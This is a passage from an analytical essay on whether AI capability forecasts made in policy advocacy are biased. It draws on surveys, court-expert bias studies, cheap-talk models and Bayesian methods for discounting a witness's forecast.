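A more serious objection is that the tests may exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with companies' data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has begun to address the gap by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the update's AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

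The panel therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with answers that a computer can check, but it may not have underestimated progress toward human-level AI. Its members' cautious forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd accepts that they were right. Revenue is again the exception, since superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

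Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Todd has some interest in this conclusion, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but the dated panel forecasts support most of it.

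### Older surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers began before the panel and show how unstable such estimates can be. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and at first found them remarkably good. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and had correctly predicted the year AI would write a high-school history essay.

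In the summer of 2022 Grace put the same questions to a new, larger group of researchers, and their forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

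Alexander suggests that many respondents weren't really forecasting. People who want to say that a problem is hard but not hopeless may give a respectable-sounding number, such as six years, whenever they are asked. If the event happens in 2023, that answer is off by one year if given in 2016 and by five if given in 2022. The survey results partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the researchers had only repeated the same number, and not at all if they had kept to particular dates.

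The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about fully automating every occupation, which seems to mean nearly the same thing, the median was 2138. The 77-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. An advocate who quotes such a survey can choose the wording whose date better suits their argument.

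The researchers changed their forecasts quickly after ChatGPT's release. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, in October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate.

Alexander's favourable verdict on the 2016 survey also looks less justified now. The researchers surveyed that year expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. AI produced such proofs in 2026, about 40 years before the first date and about 11 before the second. The 2016 group had looked accurate partly because only its short-range forecasts could be checked. It also predicted some physical and visual skills too early, including laundry and the video game Angry Birds, so it misjudged which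 tasks would be hard as well as how fast AI would improve.

### Opponents of regulation

People who argue against AI laws have a motive to make dangerous capabilities seem distant, so their forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. They seldom give dates either. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng later campaigned against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. His comparison implies that killer robots are very far off, but it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

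Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and also opposed the bill, made a more specific forecast. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He argued that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. His broader doubt about how well machines understand the physical world has held up better, since the best models still misread scenes that people find easy.

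In 2023 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He gave a condition rather than a date, and he left out dangers that don't depend on animal-like learning, such as a model that can help somebody with a biological weapon. A year later he said human-level AI might take a decade, well within the 5 to 20 years Hinton had given when warning the public. The two men disagreed far more about what governments should do than about when human-level AI might arrive.

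Sceptics' best result came from a 2016 survey. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked leading AI scientists when machines would be much smarter than the best people in practically every field. None of the 80 who replied chose "in the next 10 years", and two-thirds chose more than 25 years. Etzioni used the answers to argue that warnings about superintelligence were exaggerated, though he wasn't opposing a particular law. The ten years ended in September 2026 without such a machine.

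In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed strict rules for AI developers, told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the inability to fully explain how models reach their answers. Researchers hadn't solved it then and still haven't. The firm overstated progress because progress was the argument against regulation here.

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
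|---|---|
| Ng, 2015: killer robots are like overpopulation on Mars | Unscorable |
| Etzioni's respondents, 2016: no superintelligence within ten years | Right |
| Ganascia and colleagues, 2018: autonomous weapons perhaps delayed indefinitely | Too late |
| LeCun, 2022: text will never teach a model that the object moves | Too late |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2023: the black box problem is solved | Too early |
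| LeCun, 2024: human-level AI may take a decade | Still open |

These are well-known claims rather than a complete sample, so they can't show whether opponents forecast worse than advocates. Three of the four that can be scored are wrong, and each error favours the speaker's side of the argument. But only the weapons paper and the Lords submission addressed a proposed rule. LeCun's remark about tables was part of a scientific argument about how machines should learn.

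### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's best-known failed forecast had nothing to do with regulation. At a business conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was then a Google researcher enthusiastic about the technology, and he did not start warning governments until years later.

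Both periods have ended, and hospitals still need radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, for example, employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even in image analysis, AI has mostly helped radiologists instead of replacing them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found by 29% and cut the work of reading scans by 44%, but radiologists still made the decisions.

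AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. The site tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. This choice of predictions is at least part of the reason forecasters look reckless on its list but timid in the panels.

Hinton's forecast was at least five years too early, even though he wasn't arguing for a policy when he made it. If he had made the same forecast in 2024 while asking a government to protect medical jobs, critics would probably have blamed the error on his advocacy.

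## Does arguing for a policy shift an expert's estimate, and which way?

Some witnesses may exaggerate on purpose, but a committee can get a skewed estimate of when AI will reach a capability even if none do. People who expect danger soon may be more likely to testify. Working for one side may change what an expert sincerely believes, and listeners may drop the hedges when they repeat a claim. Much of the best evidence about these causes comes from criminal courts and pollution regulation, because researchers have studied bias there for longer.

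### Who ends up speaking

Suppose 100 equally well-informed researchers honestly estimate when machines will reach a dangerous threshold. Their median date is 2045, but ten of them expect it by 2030, and only those ten are worried enough to write to a senator. The senator hears only from researchers who expect it by 2030, and may mistake their agreement for a consensus.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect public predictions of human-level AI to skew toward early dates. People who think it is ten years away worry about it more than people who think it is a century away, so they talk about it more. Somebody writing a book about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may not mention it otherwise. People who compile predictions can add to the bias. One collection included Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer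 would pass the Turing test by 2029 but left out Mitch Kapor's bet against it.

Surveys are less skewed toward striking views than public statements are, because people answer them whether or not their view is striking. AI Impacts found that the median predicted date was earlier in public statements than in surveys, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate". Few of those statements supported a policy request. So if dates in testimony are a few years earlier than in a survey, the cause may be that the witnesses chose to speak, rather than that they were asking for a law.

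Selection also begins well before anyone speaks in public, since people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the most optimistic of them go on to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates in predictions made since 2000 as 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everybody else. AI Impacts estimates that this kind of selection could bias predictions by at most about two decades, the gap between the two groups of researchers. That estimate rests on 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers.

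These figures come from the same database in which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly found no difference between experts and non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains how the mistake probably happened. The database had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, but none for whether the person was an expert. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on an expert's unexplained judgement. Armstrong and Sotala apparently treated the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Kurzweil and several others were in both groups.

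When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession instead, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 13% of predictions from people outside the field. After Grace's correction, Sotala argued that other evidence still supported the paper's main conclusion, that experts predict AI poorly. Experts disagree widely with one another, many of their past predictions have failed, and AI forecasting lacks the conditions in which people usually develop good judgement.

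The corrected data show that the groups differ, but not why. AGI researchers may have picked their field because they were optimists, or they may have learned something that others hadn't. Futurists gave almost the same dates without doing the same research, which suggests that optimism explains at least part of the gap. But most forecasters have since underestimated progress on AI tests, so the optimists' dates look more reasonable now than they did in 2015.

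### Assigning experts to a side

Researchers have to assign experts a side themselves to find out whether taking one changes an expert's judgement. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* with psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous offenders are. They offered 118 of them free training in two standard scoring tools, and 108 returned about three weeks later for what they thought was paid work on a large legal case.

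Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* recounts that a retired lawyer met the experts for about 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The experts then all scored the same files on real sex offenders, for $100 a file. Only four guessed it was an experiment.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by an average of about three points on a checklist of psychopathic traits that runs from 0 to 40. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

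The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The gap was smaller on the second tool, which leaves less room for judgement. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When Murrie and Boccaccini showed participants the results, most thought that other kinds of expert were vulnerable, not their own. Since nobody scored the files without being assigned a side, we can't tell from the experiment whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

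In real cases experts also choose their side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would take work in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for anyone, and 20% would refuse all such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. None would work only for the prosecution. A court could therefore hear from a lopsided set of experts even if no lawyer influenced any of them.

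In a more recent experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told them they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The three groups rated the child's statement similarly credible, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined it than those working for the alleged victim did. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing explanations, which made no significant difference. Earlier experiments on such cases also had mixed results.

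### How far the courtroom results apply to forecasts

AI forecasters have more room for judgment than the experts in these studies. They have no equivalent of the psychopathy checklist's manual for deciding when machines will match the best scientists. Murrie's experts disagreed more on the tool that left more to their judgment, so a forecast with no fixed method may be even more vulnerable to bias. Forecasters also wait years to learn whether they were right, so they get little chance to notice a bias.

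Other differences suggest a weaker effect among AI scientists. A scientist who testifies about AI has usually held a public position for years, so one more hearing may change little. Colleagues know that position and can object if the scientist's forecast date suddenly changes. Murrie's experts, by contrast, judged strangers in private for a client they had just met.

Otzipka and Volbert's result may be the better guide to testimony. Two experts could believe the same range of dates is plausible, but one could tell a committee about the earliest date while the other talks about how much machines still can't do. Neither would have changed their estimate or said anything false. A committee could detect this selective emphasis by asking each witness for a median and a range, but researchers who compared only the witnesses' private estimates would find no bias.

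### When the listener knows what the speaker wants

Deliberate exaggeration has a limit, because listeners learn to expect it. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out the consequences. It models "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check.

Suppose an expert knows exactly when AI will reach a dangerous threshold. A committee drafting a law knows only that it will happen within the next 20 years, with every date equally likely. The committee wants the law to take effect on that date, because an earlier start would burden useful products and a later one would leave people exposed. The expert is more worried and wants the law to take effect two years earlier, and both of them know this.

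The expert can't credibly state an exact year. If the committee believed the stated year, an expert who knew the answer was year 10 would say 8. A committee that expected this would add two years, so the expert would say 6, and so on.

An expert can still have reason to tell the truth if the statement is vaguer. Suppose the expert says "soon" if the date is within 14 years and "later" if it isn't. The committee plans for the middle of the period it hears, which is year 7 for "soon" and year 17 for "later". An expert who knows the date is year 14 wants a law in year 12, which is five years from either plan, and so gains nothing by lying. The expert prefers the year 7 plan if the date is before year 14, and the year 17 plan if it is after. The expert therefore tells the truth, but the committee learns only which of the two periods contains the date.

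In this example, no system with three or more words would work. If the expert wanted the law at least five years early, even two words would fail, because the expert would always say "soon" and the committee would learn nothing.

The committee learns much more from "later" than from "soon". An expert who wants early action says "later" only when the date is far off, so that answer leaves only six possible years, while "soon" leaves 14. For the same reason, a campaigner's admission that a danger is distant is more informative than a warning that it is near.

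Real hearings differ from the model in several ways. No witness knows the date, and many expect to testify again, so a failed forecast may damage their credibility. Amodei, Bengio and Russell also gave their 2023 testimony under oath, although it would be very hard to prove that a witness lied about a forecast. The most important difference is that the committee in the model knows what the speaker wants, whereas people disagree about what an AI company wants when it asks for regulation.

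### Do AI companies exaggerate danger to win favourable rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest firm, gets the rules written in its own favour. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance and of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would probably "entrench Anthropic" and weaken its competitors.

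People who want regulation have also raised the question of money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

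Amodei has replied that whether regulation leads to capture depends on the regulation's content. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

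Exempting small companies partly answers the charge, since the rule wouldn't apply to newcomers until they became large. The rule could still hurt Anthropic's biggest rivals more than Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require. His work in 2016 is good evidence that he didn't invent the worry to sell a product. It doesn't show that his dates are unbiased, because someone can sincerely believe a forecast that is also profitable.

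Evidence that a rule would help a company isn't evidence that the company exaggerated a danger to get it, though critics often combine the two claims. If companies raised their forecasts to win rules, we would expect those forecasts to fall when the companies stopped wanting rules. OpenAI didn't lower its forecasts when it turned against mandatory testing.

The need to attract investors is a simpler explanation for why company heads forecast early dates. A market of $30 trillion makes sense only if AI will soon be able to do a very large share of the world's work, so a company has a reason to forecast fast progress whatever it wants from legislators. The capture theory more plausibly explains how companies describe danger than when they expect a capability. But even on danger, Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on some of their warnings to their own disadvantage by adding safeguards that block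 some legitimate users, which makes those warnings more credible than statements alone.

### What industries said regulation would cost

Opponents of regulation also make technical forecasts when they tell governments that a rule would be ruinously expensive or impossible to meet. In the 1970s, the US workplace safety agency proposed a limit of one part per million on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. The president of Firestone's plastics division warned of "economic disaster", and the agency's own consultant said that factories couldn't meet the limit. Factories met it for about $20 million a year, and the price of the plastic rose by about 6%. The economist Eban Goodstein described the case in The American Prospect in 1997, in an article that supported action on climate change.

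Goodstein's clearest comparison concerns sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. In the early 1990s, industry estimated that cutting emissions would cost power companies $1,500 a ton, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated $750. By 1997, companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $100. That price was low partly because the government had issued a generous supply of permits, so Goodstein put the true cost of cutting a ton at a quarter to a half of the EPA's estimate.

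Industry's estimate was twice the EPA's, which was itself two to four times too high. The regulator therefore also made at least half of industry's error, measured in multiples. Comparing industry's forecast only with the outcome would exaggerate the effect of self-interest.

Researchers have studied regulators' forecasts more systematically. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules with what happened later. The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. The overestimates often occurred because a rule reduced pollution by less than expected, which lowered both its cost and its benefit. The two main US agencies underestimated the cost per unit of reduction about as often as they overestimated it. A later review of 34 comparisons, *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental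 Regulation*, found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits.

An earlier version of the 28-rule study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), suggests how estimates can end up too high without anyone lying. A company has little reason to spend money finding the cheapest way to obey a rule that may never pass, so its engineers quote the price of equipment already on sale. Companies also complain loudly when an agency's estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high, so the agency corrects only its low estimates.

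The same one-sided correction could happen among people who warn about AI. If a campaign's draft report gives a date that seems too late, colleagues who fear complacency will probably object, but they may be less likely to question one that seems too early. The final report would then be biased even if every correction were justified.

Agencies also get much of their data from the industries they regulate, so the EPA's figure for sulfur dioxide may have included some of the industry's exaggeration. Similarly, independent AI forecasters rely heavily on what companies publish about their own models, so a bias in those reports could affect the forecasts that people use to check them.

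The 1999 version also mentions DuPont as a company that may have gained from a rule. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, and supported ending their use. It owned patents on promising substitutes, so it may have expected to take customers from its rivals. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer whatever DuPont's motives. Similarly, proof that a law would help Anthropic wouldn't show that its forecasts were wrong.

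### Fame and restraint

Journalists and legislators decide whose forecasts the public hears, and a confident expert with one big idea makes a better interview than one who keeps adding qualifications. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

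Tetlock's result is about overconfidence, so it doesn't predict whether a famous expert's dates will be too early or too late. LeCun became well known for doubting language models and Musk for expecting superhuman machines very soon, and both have been wrong. Fame probably makes errors in both directions larger. Fame also affects which experts a committee invites, so witnesses may be more overconfident than the field even if testifying doesn't affect them.

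Some scholars think scientists who advise governments tend to understate danger instead. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued this about climate science in a 2013 paper, *Climate change prediction*, and called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmists, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. In one of the paper's examples, the UN's climate panel left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its main 2007 sea-level projections because it couldn't model them well, which made the projected rise smaller.

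The example has a weakness: the panel said it had left those changes out, so a careful reader would have known that the true rise could be larger. But many people saw only the main figures, so the panel's caution still affected what they learned.

Something similar may have happened with AI, when Lifland chose a late date for AGI in 2021 and when Human Rights Watch passed over the military's earlier dates for autonomous weapons. Both cases show that advocates and worried forecasters don't always choose the most frightening number, though neither proves that fear of seeming alarmist caused the error.

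### How "two to three years" became two

Listeners can distort a forecast that an expert has stated carefully. In his written testimony for the July 2023 Senate hearing, Amodei gave a timeframe of two to three years for his biological warning, hedged it as a "substantial risk" and made it conditional on safeguards.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the testimony and summarised it before the witnesses spoke. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years" before some of the most severe biological dangers appeared, and added that it "may be shorter". He left out the third year and the condition about safeguards, and he described a risk as something that would happen by a certain date.

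Blumenthal thought the time might be shorter because the number and speed of chips and the effectiveness of algorithms were all increasing very quickly. But Amodei had already used those three trends to arrive at two to three years, so Blumenthal was counting them twice.

A few minutes later, Amodei repeated his own version, with "two to three years" and "substantial risk". His hedged forecast was reasonable, but someone who heard only Blumenthal, the chairman, would have expected the danger by July 2025. That was too early, because novices with AI were still failing at most basic laboratory work then.

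Blumenthal was arguing for a new regulatory agency, so he had his own reason to stress urgency. But organisations also drop hedges when they summarise their own documents.

| Careful version | Retold version |
|---|---|
| Amodei's testimony: a "substantial risk" in two to three years, without safeguards | Blumenthal: two years, perhaps less |
| Human Rights Watch's 2012 report: "some" experts predicted autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years | Its press release: "many" experts did, and some expected them sooner |
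| Anthropic's 2025 submission: powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Its website summary: "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |

All three retellings made the claim stronger. They are only a few examples that stood out, and people may be less likely to notice a retelling that weakens a claim. Still, they have an obvious common cause. A summary has to leave something out, and the qualifications are the easiest part to cut.

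### Does the error follow the argument?

If wanting a law biases forecasts, forecasts from experts who argue for regulation because AI is too capable should have dates that are too early, and forecasts from those who argue for it because AI is not capable enough should have dates that are too late. Forecasts from opponents of regulation should make dangers look distant or already solved. The cases in the earlier sections include nine fairly clear errors by people on one side or the other.

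| Claim that turned out wrong | Error that would help the speaker's case | Actual error | Arguing about a rule at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, 2012: limited visual discrimination within 50 years | Too late | Too late | Yes |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012: autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years | Too early | Too late | Yes |
| Musk, 2014: serious danger within ten years | Too early | Too early | No |
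| Ganascia and colleagues, 2018: such weapons perhaps delayed indefinitely | Too late | Too late | Yes |
| Cummings, September 2021: at most very limited robotaxis | Too late | Too late | No |
| LeCun, 2022: text will never teach a model that the object moves | Too late | Too late | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2023: the black box problem is solved | Too early | Too early | Yes |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any human by the next year | Too early | Too early | No |
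| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Too early | Too early | No |

Eight of the nine errors are in the direction that would help the speaker's case. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, eight or more would do so only about 2% of the time. But these errors aren't independent, and famous mistakes are a poor sample of forecasts.

Most of the matches also have another explanation. Forecasters with no policy to argue for also underestimated AI, which could account for the late dates from Sharkey, Ganascia and LeCun. Musk and Amodei run AI companies, and executives at Ford and Lyft who weren't warning of any danger gave dates that were just as over-optimistic. Only the matches for Cummings and Andreessen Horowitz lack such an explanation. The Human Rights Watch estimate contradicts the prediction.

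The table's last column shows that all five errors people made outside a policy argument favoured their side, compared with three of the four they made while arguing about a rule. These numbers are tiny, but if asking for a law were the main cause of bias, the pattern should be the reverse. It seems more likely that people's general view of AI shapes both their forecasts and their politics.

The table also leaves out forecasts that were right. The 2015 open letter was right that autonomous weapons were years, not decades, away. Russell was right in 2023 about what language models could write, and Cummings was right in 2016 that driverless cars weren't ready. All three forecasts came from people who were asking for regulation. Formal statements may do well partly because lawyers and colleagues check them, and partly because the writers hedge so much that few claims can be scored.

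Experts who warned that machines would soon be too capable often gave earlier dates than neutral forecasters did, as the theory predicts. But the neutral forecasters' dates were usually too late, as were most specialists' dates for the virology test. An advocate's date can therefore be biased relative to other experts' dates and still be more accurate.

### A study that could separate the causes

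No published study appears to compare what the same AI experts forecast inside and outside advocacy settings. The closest is the survey in which policy professionals gave much the same answers as other experts, but it didn't record what any of them told a legislature.

Researchers could collect the missing evidence from an existing panel that forecasts every month. Each member would privately answer the same question, such as the probability that AI will pass a stated test by a stated date. If a committee later invited some of the panelists to testify, the researchers would already have their answers from before the invitation. They would ask the question again just before the hearing, promising to keep the answers sealed and reward accuracy. Then they would ask the witnesses to give a probability for the same question in their testimony.

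Each comparison would isolate a different cause. If the invited members already gave earlier dates than the rest of the panel, that would suggest selection. If their private answers changed between the invitation and the hearing while other members' answers stayed the same, preparing to argue for one side probably changed their minds. A gap between the sealed answer and the testimony would suggest strategy or restraint, depending on its direction. The researchers could also check how newspapers and legislators repeated the number.

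The main difficulty would be finding enough witnesses. The researchers would need about 22 witnesses and 22 other panel members to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest one in Murrie's experiment, and about 63 of each to have the same chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. Only 21 people testified at the six Senate hearings that Leach studied, so the project would have to cover several years or several countries. Including written submissions could increase the sample much faster, since US agencies receive thousands of comments on AI proposals.

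## How should a policymaker discount such a forecast, and when does the discount matter?

Legislators will have to vote on AI laws long before anyone finishes a study like that. In the meantime, they can estimate how far an advocate's forecast should change their minds, how wide a range to put around its date, and whether any reasonable discount would change their vote. The following example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers, which aren't estimates of any real danger.

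### Weighing the witness

Suppose a committee is considering a law to restrict lock-picking robots. It is worried about a robot good enough to let a burglar open an ordinary front door, and its members think there is a 20% chance that someone will build one within three years. Then an advocate of the law testifies that someone will do so.

How much an advocate's warning should change a committee's estimate depends on how often the advocate would give it even if it were wrong. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular robot will arrive within three years. The advocate would warn of it 90% of the time if it was going to arrive by then, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. In 100 such hearings, the robot would be on its way in 20, and the advocate would warn of it in 18 of those. The advocate would also warn of it in 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would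 be correct, so the committee should raise its estimate from 20% to 27%.

The committee can calculate this faster with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely someone is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. The committee converts its initial 20% probability to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplies by 1.5 to get 0.375. Dividing 0.375 by 1.375 converts the odds back to a probability of about 27%.

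| Witness and statement | Chance of saying it if the robot will arrive | Chance of saying it if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Committee's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate: "within three years" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Disinterested expert: "within three years" | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Disinterested expert: "not within three years" | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |
| Advocate: "not within three years" | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

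The disinterested expert misses more real dangers than the advocate does but raises far fewer false alarms, so a warning from the expert counts for much more. Reassurance counts for more when it comes from the advocate, whose most useful statements are those against their own interest. If an advocate who wants the law still says the robot is more than three years away, the estimate falls to 6%, lower than the disinterested expert could bring it.

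When a campaigner argues that a technology is not capable enough, the committee has to allow for a bias towards understating its capability. Suppose another campaigner wants to stop fire brigades replacing locksmiths with robots, and would say "robots won't be able to do it within three years" 90% of the time if that was true and 60% of the time if it was false. If the committee thought there was a 20% chance that robots would be able to do the job by then, hearing this forecast would lower its estimate only to 14%. If the campaigner instead admitted that they would be able to, the estimate would rise to 50%.

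Before discounting a forecast, the committee has to work out which answer helps the witness. This is easy when the witness is a campaigner, but harder when the witness heads an AI company and may want both a law and investors.

The 60% false-alarm rate is the least certain number in the example. If it were 30%, the advocate's warning would raise the estimate to 43%. If it were 85%, the estimate would rise only slightly, to 21%. The starting estimate matters at least as much. With the false-alarm rate at 60%, a committee that started at 5% would move to 7%, and one that started at 50% would move to 60%.

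A committee can reasonably take its starting estimate from a panel of forecasters, as long as it remembers that recent panels underestimated AI's progress on tests. The panel's members may already have read the advocate's forecast. If they took it into account, a committee that adjusts the panel's estimate for it again will count it twice.

The likelihood ratio applies only to claims that rest on the advocate's word. If the advocate presents a test result, the committee can judge the test on its merits, but it should also ask what other tests the advocate ran and left out.

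### Five witnesses or one source

If five advocates give the same warning and their judgements are independent, the committee multiplies its odds by 1.5 five times. The combined ratio of about 7.6 raises the estimate to 66%, which is higher than the disinterested expert alone could raise it.

Independence is a demanding condition. Once we know whether the robot will arrive, we must be unable to use one advocate's forecast to predict the next one's. If all five took their date from the same report, the committee has heard only one warning, and its estimate should stay at 27%. In a real case, Sharkey's warnings and the 2012 Human Rights Watch report seemed separate but overlapped, because Sharkey had influenced the report.

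Most groups of witnesses fall in between. If five advocates share so much evidence that they count as only two independent ones, the estimate is 36%. The committee can roughly gauge the overlap by asking each witness where the date came from. It should also ask who chose the witnesses.

### Correcting the date

When a forecaster or group has a long enough record, the committee can use that record instead. For each past forecast, it divides the actual wait by the predicted wait. A forecast of two years for something that took three gives a ratio of 1.5.

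Suppose the median ratio for lock-picking forecasts is 1.5, and the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.7. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the ratios lie between half the median and twice the median. A forecast of "three years" then becomes a median of 4.5 years, with an 80% range from about 1.8 to 11 years. The robot has a 28% chance of arriving within three years.

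That is almost the same as the 27% from weighing the witness, but only because of the numbers in this example. The committee should not apply both corrections, because they adjust for the same bias. Weighing the witness makes more sense when the forecaster has no track record, and correcting the date makes more sense when the forecaster has a long one.

The British government already corrects forecasts this way. In *The Green Book 2026*, HM Treasury (2026) tells officials to allow for optimism bias, the tendency of project planners to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. Officials must adjust the figures at the outset, and should base the adjustment on the average error in their own organisation's past forecasts.

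Officials without such a record can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study of large public projects. They start by adding 4% to the planned construction time for an ordinary building, or 54% to the time and 200% to the capital cost for equipment and software development. The guidance calls these figures upper bounds, but they are the average overruns of past projects against their early plans, so many projects did worse.

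Adding 54% to a three-year forecast gives about 4.6 years, close to the example's 4.5.

The Treasury lets officials reduce the adjustment once they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. In its example of a specialist hospital, the full adjustment lengthens a planned 28 months of building to 39, but only to 36 if the managers have taken steps such as checking the site and hiring experienced contractors. Someone independent should verify these steps before officials reduce the adjustment. A committee could similarly apply a smaller discount to an expert's forecast if the expert has defined the threshold exactly and let outsiders check the evidence.

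Public projects overrun far more often than they finish early, so adding time to the plan usually makes it more accurate. That adjustment does not carry over to AI forecasts, which have been wrong in both directions.

| Forecast | Claimed wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019: driverless Tesla taxis | About 1 year | About 6 years | About 6 |
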